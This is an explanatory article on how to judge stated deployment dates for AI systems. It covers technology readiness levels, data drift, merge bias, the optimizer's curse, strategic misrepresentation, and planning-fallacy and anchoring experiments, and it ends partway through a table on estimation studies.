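# Stated deployment dates for advanced AI systems, and how designs on paper become working systems

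## What a deployment date claims and what lies between a design and a product

A deployment date is a public statement of when people will be able to use a technology. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often give such dates, sometimes when the system exists only as an architecture document, a written design of its parts and how they will work together. To meet the date, somebody first has to build a working implementation, meaning code or hardware that does what the design describes and that outsiders can test. The system then has to reach production, meaning regular use by its intended users, with someone responsible for keeping it working.

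Investors, customers, governments and safety researchers plan around these dates. Developers have missed some by years and met or beaten others, so there is no easy rule for how far to trust a new one. Judging it starts with working out what the speaker claimed and how much of the system existed when they made the claim.

### Promise, forecast or goal

The sentence "The system will be in use by the end of 2028" can be a promise, a forecast or a goal. In a contract with a hospital, it is a promise. The hospital may rely on it, and the company owes something if it misses the date. If a chief scientist says it when an interviewer asks what is likely, it is a forecast, and it carries a probability whether or not the scientist gives one. If a manager puts it on a slide to focus a team, it is a goal. The manager may deliberately pick a date that the team has a one in five chance of meeting, expecting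 that the team would get less done with an easier date.

Missing a date means something different for a promise, a forecast, and a goal. A missed promise is a breach. A missed forecast may not be a mistake, because a forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten, and it takes a run of forecasts to judge the forecaster. A missed goal is even weaker evidence of a mistake. About the most we can infer from a goal is that the team probably didn't think it could finish sooner, since few teams aim to finish later than they think they could.

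"Will" fits all three, so a speaker can later call a statement an aspiration when the audience heard a promise. OpenAI called its plan to have an automated research intern by September 2026 a "goal", but many dates come with no label. It helps to record the exact words on the day they are said. If the wording is ambiguous, reading the date as a goal is the cautious choice because it assumes least about what the speaker believes.

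### What has to happen by the date

Suppose a company announces in January 2027 that its AI clerk for medical records will "arrive in 2028". A first prototype runs in March 2028. In June it gets the top score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing systems. The company's own staff start using it in October. Forty clinics get access in February 2029 (a limited release), and anyone can buy it in November 2029 (a general release). Clinics keep complaining about lost entries until mid-2031, when the clerk starts working dependably at scale.

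The system arrived in 2028 if arrival means the prototype, the benchmark or the staff trial. Measured by general release, it slipped almost eleven months, where slip is the time between the first stated date and the actual one, and measured by dependable use, it slipped about two and a half years. A company can therefore say it met its date without lying, by choosing afterwards which event counts as arrival.

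Some dates refer to when a system will reach general capability, the ability to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, rather than when it will be released. A laboratory could reach general capability and keep the system in-house, or sell a product as generally capable when it isn't. Forecasters also set their own tests for general capability, so two people can name the same year and mean different things.

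The gap between these events can be wide even when the technology works. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool that estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Extending the data collection to more schools took over six more months, because each site had its own approvals and access rules and the school calendar limited when anyone could act. By May 2026 about a dozen schools had used the tool. A second system, which listens to children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty, was also still in a limited pilot. Before allowing wider use, reviewers wanted rules on who could see a child's risk score, a route for referrals and a plan for changes of leadership. The researchers know both projects from the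 inside and chose them to motivate a checklist, so the two cases cannot show how common the pattern is. They do show that the date a model is ready is a separate claim from the date schools will have a working system.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, makes the same distinction for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent can do well in tests even though nobody has approved it, monitors it or can undo its changes. Bousetouane works for a company that makes software for such checks, but the distinction doesn't depend on the company's product.

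### The nine readiness levels

Engineers use technology readiness levels (TRLs) as a standard measure of how far a technology has developed. A NASA researcher devised the first scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the version now in general use has nine. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the office that audits US federal programmes, bases a technology's level on what a team has demonstrated and how closely the test conditions resembled real use. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a European Commission report that applies the scale to AI, groups levels 1 to 4 as laboratory work, 5 and 6 as tests in realistic conditions, and 7 to 9 as tests in the real setting.

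*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the readiness scale to systems that learn from data, using ten levels numbered 0 to 9. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) merges that version with the European reading and a third framework into a single nine-level scale, and includes a table for converting between them. The examples below come from projects that Lavin and colleagues describe, with their levels converted to the nine-level scale. Most are from one project, a NASA camera network that looks for meteors.

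| TRL | What the team has shown | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, on paper | Doctors set down which diseases cause which symptoms, and researchers check mathematically that data could answer the diagnostic question |
| 2 | A possible use, still speculative | Researchers explore sample footage to learn how a meteor differs from a satellite, a cloud or the eyes of a cat looking into the camera |
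| 3 | Proof of concept for separate parts | A new image model picks out abnormal pictures in synthetic data |
| 4 | Parts that work together in the laboratory | A team links its inference software to a million-line particle physics simulator without rewriting the simulator |
| 5 | Parts that work in realistic conditions | The meteor team trains models on difficult real footage and compares them with existing methods |
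| 6 | A prototype in realistic conditions | A web portal lets outsiders check the previous night's detections |
| 7 | A prototype in the real setting | The detector joins the existing camera network |
| 8 | A finished system that passes its tests | The team runs deployment tests, and holds back one promising feature so as not to delay the launch |
| 9 | Sustained real use | The detector runs while the team watches for new false alarms, such as fireflies in Australia and New Zealand |

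An architecture document belongs at level 1 or 2, depending on the definition used. In the US Defense Department's software version, which GAO reprints, level 1 covers the basic properties of a software architecture, mathematical formulations and general algorithms. A design that also names a practical use fits that department's level 2, even if the use is speculative and unproven. NASA's software version is stricter, because its level 2 includes code for the basic principles and experiments on synthetic data. Vasquez and colleagues likewise keep a design at level 1 until somebody has run an experiment. Many designs have arguably not completed even level 1, because NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* requires a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research to complete it.

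A longer or more detailed design does not change this. In the Defense Department's software version of the scale, architecture work begins at level 4 and the system architecture is in place by level 5, after tests of the separate components. A thorough design written before those tests can therefore look like level 5 paperwork with only level 1 evidence behind it. Vasquez and colleagues count only completed work toward a level, not plans or aspirations.

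Lavin and colleagues assign a system the maturity level of its least mature component, and Vasquez and colleagues add that a project does not inherit the maturity of a ready-made model it includes. A design that joins a widely used language model to an untried memory module is therefore only as mature as the memory module, though the language model can make it look more mature.

Readiness also depends on how broadly a system is meant to be used. In an example from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, a driverless train may be ready for one underground line and far from ready for the general railway. They found high levels only among systems with narrow uses. Their ratings date from 2022, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since. The evidence must still match the breadth of the claim, as it did in those ratings, so a successful pilot in one clinic does not put a "general medical assistant"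 at level 7.

The numbers rank systems but do not measure time, so one step may take a week and the next several years. GAO states that a readiness assessment does not test whether a project can meet its schedule, although it has found that low readiness at the start is associated with delays and higher costs.

### How an AI system moves back down

A system that learns from data can drop a level even if nobody changes it, because its behaviour depends on its training data and its inputs keep changing. Engineers call this change data drift. Smoke or a change in the weather can cause it for the meteor detector. Lavin and colleagues also show a sample record for a tool that sorts images of brain tissue, which warns that a change of imaging source means retraining the whole model, so a hospital that buys a new scanner in effect sends the software back to development.

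Browne and Bailey argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that a military AI system can pass a level 7 demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data, as when a vision system trained on desert scenes is used in a jungle. A system that was ready at deployment can also become "un-ready" later. They would add five checks to the usual readiness levels: whether the system pursues what its commanders intend, whether testing justifies confidence in it, whether anyone governs it after release, whether its data suit the mission, and whether its operators know how to use it. They concede that the first check is partly a matter of judgement, and that an AI system may need thousands of simulated trials where a physical system needs a few. A deployment date that assumes a single field demonstration leaves out most of this work.

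People also send systems back deliberately, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. They describe three forms. In a discovery switchback, engineers find a gap when they join the parts and return a component to research. In a review switchback, the people who approve each level send something back, often because funding or priorities have changed. An embedded switchback follows a rule that the team set in advance. The most important such rule returns a system already in use to level 7 or earlier after any change to a component, because even a small improvement in one part of a learned system can upset the rest.

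A schedule that runs straight from level 1 to level 9 leaves no time for switchbacks, or returns to earlier levels. Lavin and colleagues argue that switchbacks are a normal part of the work and that trying to suppress them may do harm. They support this with their own projects but don't compare teams that used their method with teams that did not, so how much time the method saves remains unknown. It takes much less evidence to show that switchbacks happen and take time.

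A launch also does not settle a system's readiness level. Vasquez and colleagues reserve level 9 for systems whose operators monitor them for drift and have a process for retraining or feedback; without monitoring, a launched product stays at level 8. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that general use may expose a safety flaw that forces the operator to withdraw the system and reconsider its level.

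### Judging a date from similar cases

Forecasters can estimate when a project will finish from the details of its plan (the inside view) or from the record of similar projects (the outside view). Those similar projects are called the reference class, and a base rate is how often some outcome, such as reaching production, occurred among them. The schedule ratio is a project's actual duration divided by the duration its team first planned, so a ratio of 1.5 means the work took 50% longer than first planned.

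In an invented example, a company has a design and plans three months to collect data, five to train the model, two to test it and two to roll it out. The inside view gives 12 months. Of ten earlier projects that also began with a design, four were cancelled and six reached production, so the base rate for production is 60%. The six had schedule ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0. Multiplying 12 months by the median ratio, 1.5, gives 18 months.

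The middle estimate of 18 months assumes that the project finishes rather than being cancelled. Only three of the ten projects reached production within 1.5 times their planned time, so the chance of production by month 18 is about 30%. The chance of meeting the original date is 10%.

It is hard to choose the right reference class for a base rate. ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression* reports that most projects in the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme start at levels 1 to 3, and almost half of all projects reach levels 6 to 8 by the end. But a demonstration at level 6 is still well short of production, and these projects had already won public money. A company's unfunded design may belong to a class with a lower success rate.

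### What makes a date gradable

To grade a date, people need a defined event, a deadline and a grader other than the developer. "Our clerk arrives in 2028" has only a loose deadline. A gradable version would be "By 31 December 2028, any clinic in the country can buy the clerk without a waiting list, and an outside auditor has found errors in fewer than 1% of a random sample of its records." A forecaster should add a probability. A goal can be just as gradable as a promise, so people can measure a delay without first settling which one the speaker intended.

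The definition of the event needs as much care as the deadline, because a developer who judges whether it met its own date can also choose the test. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model rate the technology readiness level (TRL) of ten master's and doctoral theses from written summaries. The average was 4.7 with the original TRL wording and 6.2 with the European wording for AI. Under the European wording, six of the theses were rated level 7, a prototype in real operation, including one whose algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The researchers' own method, which splits the judgement among several model graders and takes the lowest rating, gave an average of 4.5. There were no expert ratings to show which average was most accurate, but all three came from the same theses.

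## Theories of why planned dates are missed

A team can estimate every task honestly and well and still announce a date it will probably miss, because of how the tasks combine. Other delays come from how funders choose between proposals and from what developers gain by naming an early date. Psychologists add the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own task to take less time than similar tasks have taken. However, several of the mechanisms below would make projects late even if nobody had that bias.

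### Parallel parts

Suppose several teams build the parts of a system at the same time, and nobody can assemble it until the last part is ready. Each part has an 80% chance of being on time, and a delay in one doesn't make a delay in another more or less likely. The chance that all of them are on time is the product of the separate chances, a rule that *Estimating the Probability of Meeting a Deadline in Hierarchical Plans* (2015) applies to parallel tasks in general. For three parts it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, and for ten parts it is 11%. Each of the ten team leaders can therefore truthfully report that their part will probably be on time, even though the project has an 89% chance of being late.

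Finishing several parallel tasks takes longer on average than finishing any one of them, an effect schedulers call merge bias. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, explains it with dice. If a task takes as many days as a die shows, it averages 3.5 days. Two such tasks in parallel take as long as the higher of two dice, which averages about 4.5 days, even though each task still averages 3.5.

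GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives a real example, the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter. In February 2011, two months after a programme review had listed a single risk, the ship's schedule had 3,920 activities left. The milestone that most worried the builder was already five days behind, and 57 activities had to finish before it. Even if each activity had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all 57 would do so was only 56%, assuming they were independent.

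Independence is a strong assumption, though. *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues, 2012) shows that activity times within a project are usually correlated. One shortage of computing power can delay every team at once, and one good manager can help them all. If ten parts were always late together or on time together, the chance of the project finishing on time would be 80% rather than 11%. Most projects probably fall between those figures.

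### Skewed durations

A task can run over by years, but it can't finish before it starts, so durations tend to have a long tail on the late side. Forecasters often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Trietsch and colleagues support this choice with field data. Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues (2023), in *Activity delay patterns in project networks*, found the same shape in the delays of 180 construction schedules after correcting for known risk factors.

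A project might have a median duration of 24 months and a sigma of 0.5, where sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration. The most likely duration is then 24 × e^(−0.25), or 18.7 months, and the mean is 24 × e^(0.125), or 27.2 months. A manager who plans around an accurate estimate of the most likely duration will allow 18.7 months and have a 31% chance of finishing on time.

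Splitting the work into stages makes this worse. If six independent stages run in sequence, each with a median of 4 months and the same sigma, their most likely durations again add up to 18.7 months, but the chance of finishing all six by then is only about 5%. Short and long stages partly offset each other, so the total tends to be close to the mean of 27.2 months, well after the planned date.

In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) suspects that developers estimate a task's median duration well but its mean duration badly. If a task is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, the median is one week and the mean is 1.17 weeks. Trietsch and colleagues also allow for what they call the Parkinson effect, in which people who finish early don't report it. If a developer who finishes Bernhardsson's task in half a week hands it over only when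 the planned week is up, the mean rises to 1.33 weeks, because early finishes no longer offset late ones.

In 1959, a team working on the US Navy's Polaris missile published a partial remedy, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). The planner gives an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each task, and PERT averages them, counting the most likely figure four times. Guesses of 12, 18 and 48 months give an average of 22 months. PERT adds up the averages along the longest chain of tasks and ignores the other chains, so it corrects for skew but not for merge bias. Ballesteros-Pérez notes that PERT's inventors admitted in the original paper that their expected times were "always too small".

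The two corrections can be similar in size. In an example from the Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis*, a plan with three parallel paths takes 17 days by adding up the planned durations on the longest path, 21 days by PERT, and 24 days on average when the merging of the paths is also counted. Merging matters little when one path is much longer than the rest, but a great deal when many paths are about equally long and uncertain. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project of the second kind, whose manager would have thought it very likely to finish on time when it was very unlikely to.

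### From one good run to a dependable product

Suppose an AI system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the job. It will complete a ten-step demonstration without error 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A presenter who can try the 100-step job three times has a 75% chance of getting a perfect run to show.

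To complete 99 long jobs out of 100, the same system would need to get 99.99% of steps right, which means making errors a hundred times less often. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of jobs fail, the team would then need to see it complete about 300 jobs in a row. A genuine demonstration can therefore come long before a dependable product, and most of the work may remain when the system first looks finished.

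The calculation is too pessimistic for many uses, because people and software can catch errors. If the system detects and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, and it completes 90% of the 100-step jobs. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult jobs, so more of the other jobs are error-free. The length of the gap depends a lot on who checks the work, since someone who reads every draft can make good use of a system that a hospital couldn't allow to update records unsupervised.

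### Picking the earliest date

A funder often compares several proposals and backs one, and an early date counts in a proposal's favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that choosing the option that looks best leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper is about the value of investments, but the argument also applies to dates.

Suppose three laboratories would each need 30 months, and each gives an honest estimate that is right on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months. If the funder picks the earliest date, Smith and Winkler's figures for normally distributed errors imply that the chosen estimate will be too optimistic by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, or about 5 months. With ten laboratories, it will be too optimistic by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 9 months. The errors of all ten would roughly cancel,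 but the funder is affected only by the error in the chosen estimate.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that can be applied to dates. Suppose a planner picks the project with the earliest estimated finish date. That project can't be faster than the truly fastest project, and its estimate can't be later than the fastest project's estimate. It therefore slips at least as much as the fastest project would have. If the estimates are unbiased, the fastest project's slip averages zero, so the chosen project's slip averages zero or more.

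The winning date is most over-optimistic when the laboratories are equally fast. If the three really needed 24, 30 and 36 months, the funder would pick the fastest 73% of the time, and the winning date would still be about 3 months too early on average. The original paper implied little more than one month in this case. Smith and Winkler (2007) explain in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that a simulation error had made the effect look too small. The effect does shrink when laboratories share errors. If they all rely on the same mistaken forecast of chip supply, for example, choosing between them adds less to the mistake.

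Smith and Winkler propose treating an estimate as a noisy measurement and adjusting it toward what one would have expected beforehand. If comparable projects take 30 months on average, and their actual durations vary about as much as the estimates err, an estimate of 20 months should be adjusted to 25. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, a fair objection when a design has few close precedents. Some correction is still better than none, because accepting the 20 months unchanged assumes that the estimate has no error.

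The problem extends beyond funders. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, warn that a popular way of evaluating decision rules learned from data overstates their benefits for a related reason. Newspapers probably introduce a similar bias in dates when they report the boldest of a dozen forecasts.

### Incentives to name an early date

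A developer may also know that a date is too early and give it anyway. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate and systematic distortion of information for strategic purposes. Most of the evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg's research on large public works and concerns costs and benefits more than dates.

Flyvbjerg's main argument, made with Holm and Buhl in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), is that honest optimists would notice their mistakes, so their estimates should become more accurate over time. The three found no such improvement and concluded that optimism could not be the primary cause of the low estimates. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2009) also cites two studies, one British and one American, in which forecasters talked about deliberately underestimating costs. A transport planner quoted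 in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) said "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

The testimony shows that some planners do this. The argument from learning is weaker than it looks, because the optimizer's curse would also persist for decades. As long as funders choose the most attractive estimates and nobody corrects for that, the chosen projects will keep falling short of their estimates, even if the estimators are honest. Flyvbjerg later took a more mixed view. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) describes a grey area in which people sincerely come to believe the assessment that suits them, so that even they may not know whether they are deceiving anyone.

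The balance between optimism and strategic misrepresentation probably varies with the stakes. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) argues that optimism explains more where political and organisational pressure is low, and strategic misrepresentation more where it is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* makes this testable by proposing that bias comes mainly from optimism in small projects and mainly from politics in big strategic ones. An AI company raising billions looks more like the second kind, though the proposition was written with public projects in mind.

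Software companies have a further motive. Vaporware is the name for products that a company announces long before they exist. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late. Some companies, they argued, announce too early on purpose to discourage rivals from developing a competing product. (The other 53% were on time or nearly so, which is worth remembering before one dismisses every announcement.)

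Economists disagree about which companies gain from false product announcements. The usual view is that dominant companies use them to keep competitors out. *Vaporware* (2008), a theoretical paper, argues that they benefit only a company with a small market share and a new product that would be a large improvement, because an announcement makes the company's own customers wait as well as its rival's.

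Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, model announcements as "cheap talk", statements that cost nothing to make, and find that they can still carry some information about a product's quality when the company has a reputation to protect. Their model is about quality, not dates, but it gives some reason to trust a company's dates more when it will need people to believe its later ones.

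### The case for ambitious dates

The economist Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, thought that many good projects would never begin if planners knew every difficulty in advance. People underestimate how hard a task will be, but they also underestimate their own ability to solve problems, and the two errors can cancel. He called this the Hiding Hand because it hides difficulties from us for our own good.

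Hirschman's leading example is the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. Bamboo supplied about 85% of its raw material. In the mill's seventh year of operation, the bamboo flowered, which happens once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers imported pulp, organised bamboo collection from villages across the region, cut other timber and began research into faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than it started with. He added that it is better for trouble to come late, after people have committed their money and prestige, because they try harder to rescue a project they can't easily abandon. He conceded that they may also keep spending money on a failing project.

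Hirschman's argument supports starting a project but gives little support to its planned date. Several of the projects he counts as successes ran very late, including a Uruguayan scheme to improve pasture that succeeded after what he calls "extraordinary delays". One of his observations also counts against detailed plans. Experts who don't know what will solve a problem, he says, tend to recommend a comprehensive programme that gives every component equal emphasis, and the length of the list hides their ignorance. A long architecture document could mislead in the same way, by describing a component that nobody knows how to build as confidently as one already on the market.

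Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested Hirschman's Hiding Hand theory on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If Hirschman were right about the typical project, benefits should have exceeded forecasts by more than costs did. On average, costs were 39% above estimate and benefits were 10% below. Among the 327 projects with figures for both, only 22% fitted Hirschman's pattern. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also point out that Hirschman had studied just 11 projects. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), a later reply to critics, Flyvbjerg accepts that the Hiding Hand exists but denies that it is typical.

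That reply is strong for bridges and railways but weaker for research, partly because its measure of benefits is first-year use, such as the number of passengers, which leaves out what people learned along the way. A bridge can also carry only so much traffic, while a company can copy working software for millions of users. An investor might accept a 22% success rate if the successes paid for everything else, but the stated dates would be no more accurate.

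A simpler defence of ambitious dates is that people work to the time they have. Suppose the team on the earlier project, with its median of 24 months, always uses all the time until its deadline, even when it could finish early. With a comfortable deadline of 30 months, it misses the date 33% of the time and finishes after 34.3 months on average. With a deadline of 18.7 months, it misses the date 69% of the time but finishes after 28.6 months on average. The tight deadline is a worse forecast, but it gets the product out almost six months sooner. A real team might respond to the pressure by cutting tests, and would then lose part of that gain to later repairs.

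### What can make a date too late

By the same arithmetic, reusing working parts makes a project more likely to finish on time. If seven of the ten parallel parts already exist and work, only three can be late, and the chance of finishing on time rises from 11% to 51%. This assumes that the old parts fit the new system without much alteration. A forecaster who counts components without checking which ones are new will predict a date that is too late.

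Growing computing power can also shorten a project considerably. A training run that would take 24 months on a laboratory's current computers will finish in about 15 months if the laboratory's computing power doubles steadily every 12 months and the run can use new machines as they arrive. Better tools, including AI that writes code, shorten only the parts of the work they apply to. If coding takes up half of a 24-month project and a tool doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 18 months.

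Estimates in other fields sometimes turn out too pessimistic. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that companies facing a new regulation have sometimes found cheaper ways to comply than anyone expected, and that small studies of US regulatory forecasts find errors in both directions and no systematic bias. They attribute the lack of bias to technical skill, distance from politics and public accountability. This suggests that late delivery isn't inevitable, and that a forecast deserves more trust when the forecaster has nothing to sell.

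### What the records should show

Nearly all of these mechanisms make projects late, so we can tell which of them is operating from the pattern of delays, but not from the average delay.

| Mechanism | What to expect in the records if it matters |
|---|---|
| Parallel parts | Projects slip more often the more new parts they have to bring together, even when most parts are on time |
| Skewed durations | A few very long delays pull the mean slip well above the median |
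| Compounded reliability | Demonstrations arrive on time and dependable service arrives late, with the longest gaps where jobs are long and errors are costly |
| Picking the earliest date | Slip grows with the number of competing proposals, even when the estimators have nothing to gain |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Private estimates are later than public ones, and slip is worst when funding is at stake |
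| Vaporware | Companies announce earliest when a rival's product is about to win customers |
| Hiding Hand | Projects finish late but bring more than their planners promised |
| Deadlines that focus work | Teams with tight dates miss them more often, yet finish sooner than similar teams with loose dates |
| Reuse, computing power and tools | Early finishes are most common where the parts already work or where computing power was the main obstacle |

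## Experiments on how people estimate completion times

Optimism, incentives and waiting for the slowest of several parallel tasks can all delay the same project, so its records rarely show how much each contributed. Researchers can separate these causes with experiments in which people have no incentive to promise an early date. They can ask participants to predict when they will finish a task, change one thing about the question, and compare the predictions with the actual completion times.

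### Theses and bicycle repairs

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department, attributed the planning fallacy to the inside view, which they called the internal approach. Late materials, strikes and bad weather are each unlikely to delay a building, but their chances add up, as the risks of parallel parts do, and people are bad at judging the total intuitively. Adding a margin for delay rarely helps enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the first one. They argued that wishful thinking could not be the whole explanation, because people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

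They had little evidence about planning itself. It came mainly from the habits of scientists and writers, and from a 1970 study of engineers who estimated repair times at power stations. They said nobody had systematically evaluated their proposed remedies.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded the actual submission dates.

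| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their best estimate. More than half missed even their worst-case date, although the gap between the average worst case and the average result was small enough to be due to chance. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. Their final delays are unknown, but including them would make the gap larger.

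Most errors were small. Many students finished within five or ten days of their best estimate, hardly anyone finished much earlier, and a few finished very late. The theory of task durations predicts this skewed pattern. Students who predicted later dates also tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. If the same holds for developers, their dates may be a fair guide to which of two systems will arrive first, even when both dates are too early.

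Buehler and colleagues also tested whether the students might have named early dates to impress the interviewer. They asked another 104 students about one academic task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that each student meant to finish within a week. Telling some of them that the study would test the accuracy of their predictions made no difference. On average, the students expected to finish the academic tasks in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and expected to finish the others in 5.0 days but took 9.2. They had felt about 70 to 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but met only 37% of those for academic tasks and 43% of the rest.

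Sixty-two of these students had a deadline for the academic task that somebody else had set, on average 12.9 days away. They predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and actually took 11.0, so most met the deadline but missed their own prediction. The deadlines correlated strongly with actual finishing times (0.82) and only weakly with predicted ones (0.23). Missing a deadline has worse consequences for a student than missing a private forecast. The same may be true of a company that has signed a contract for one date and mentioned another in an interview, though students' essays are weak evidence about companies.

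### Remembering earlier delays

In another experiment, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about problems with earlier projects. On average, the students were 84% sure of their predictions, and 44% finished in time.

An obvious remedy is to remind people when they finished similar work in the past. Buehler and colleagues tried this with 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group predicted their finishing times without prompting. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this tutorial if they kept to their usual habits, and described a plausible way that could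 happen.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past alone had no reliable effect. Students could report that they usually finished about a day before a deadline and then predict that this time they would finish several days before it. Their predictions changed only when they connected the past to the task in hand. Even then, the third group's individual predictions were no more accurate than the others'. Its members more often predicted dates that were too late, and on average these errors cancelled out the predictions that were too early.

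A correction of this kind therefore helps someone planning around many dates more than someone relying on a single one. Buehler and colleagues also couldn't tell whether recalling its record caused the third group's result, because the group had also imagined a slower scenario, which might have been enough on its own.

Students who predicted from their past record would have done badly, since they finished this tutorial well before their usual time. Outsiders had the same problem. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about members of the unprompted group and asked when those people would finish. The outsiders thought more about obstacles and past performance, and predicted 8.5 days on average, when the actual average was 6.8. Their predictions were 1.7 days too late, while those of the people doing the task had been 1.3 days too early. Sceptics of a stated date can evidently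 predict too late a date themselves, particularly if the new task is easier than the ones they remember.

### Splitting a task into parts

Most planners break a job into pieces before estimating it. When the pieces serve only as reminders, psychologists call this unpacking. In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. People who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer estimates than people who answered directly, according to Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*. Kruger and Evans concluded that people don't naturally think through a complicated task in enough detail, and that making a list helps them include parts they would have missed.

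Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect depends on which parts the list contains. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a dictionary entry on a computer. Students whose question mentioned italics and bold type, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students who saw no list. Students whose question mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, gave longer estimates than the italics and bold group.

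Estimates also depend on where the named step falls in the sequence. In a second experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after a run. Those whose question mentioned the first step, taking off their running clothes, gave longer estimates than those whose question mentioned the last step, putting on the clothes they had chosen. The researchers suggested that people imagine what comes after the named step in more detail than what comes before it. When a list named only steps that people would have thought of anyway, estimates didn't change.

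These experiments could not measure the accuracy of the estimates, because the participants did not actually format the entry or go on the date. A longer estimate is more accurate only if the original was too short. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) tested online workers recruited through Amazon and found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy.

These findings apply to an architecture document, which is a long list of parts. Readers may well give a later date after seeing a hard component they had overlooked. But if the document mostly describes familiar parts, or the final steps of packaging and release, its length is no reason to expect a better estimate and could even make the estimate too short.

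### A client's hoped-for date

People also base their estimates partly on numbers they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Jørgensen, a Norwegian researcher who studies software estimates, describes several tests in the slides for *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (2008). In one, software professionals at a seminar estimated the work needed for the same system. Some read that the customer thought 1,000 hours reasonable, others read the same about 50 hours, and a third group read no figure. The instructions said that the customer knew very little about the matter and that the figure should not affect the estimate. The average estimate was 555 hours in the 1,000-hour group, 99 hours in the 50-hour group and 456 hours in the group that read no figure. Most of the professionals said that the customer's figure had not influenced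 them at all.

Estimators at work have more time and more at stake than people doing a seminar exercise, so Jørgensen and his colleague Grimstad paid 46 software companies, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, an average of about $1,500 each to estimate five projects. The companies didn't know they were in an experiment, but they knew they wouldn't get the contract to build the systems, which removed the usual reason to bid low. The researchers randomly chose which companies received an altered specification.

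| What the researchers changed | Result in a classroom or seminar (averages) | Result among paid companies (medians) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text on fewer pages | 117 hours against 173, or 32% lower | 295 hours against 330, or 11% lower |
| A very low figure from the client | 99 hours against 456, or 78% lower | 724 hours against 956, or 24% lower |
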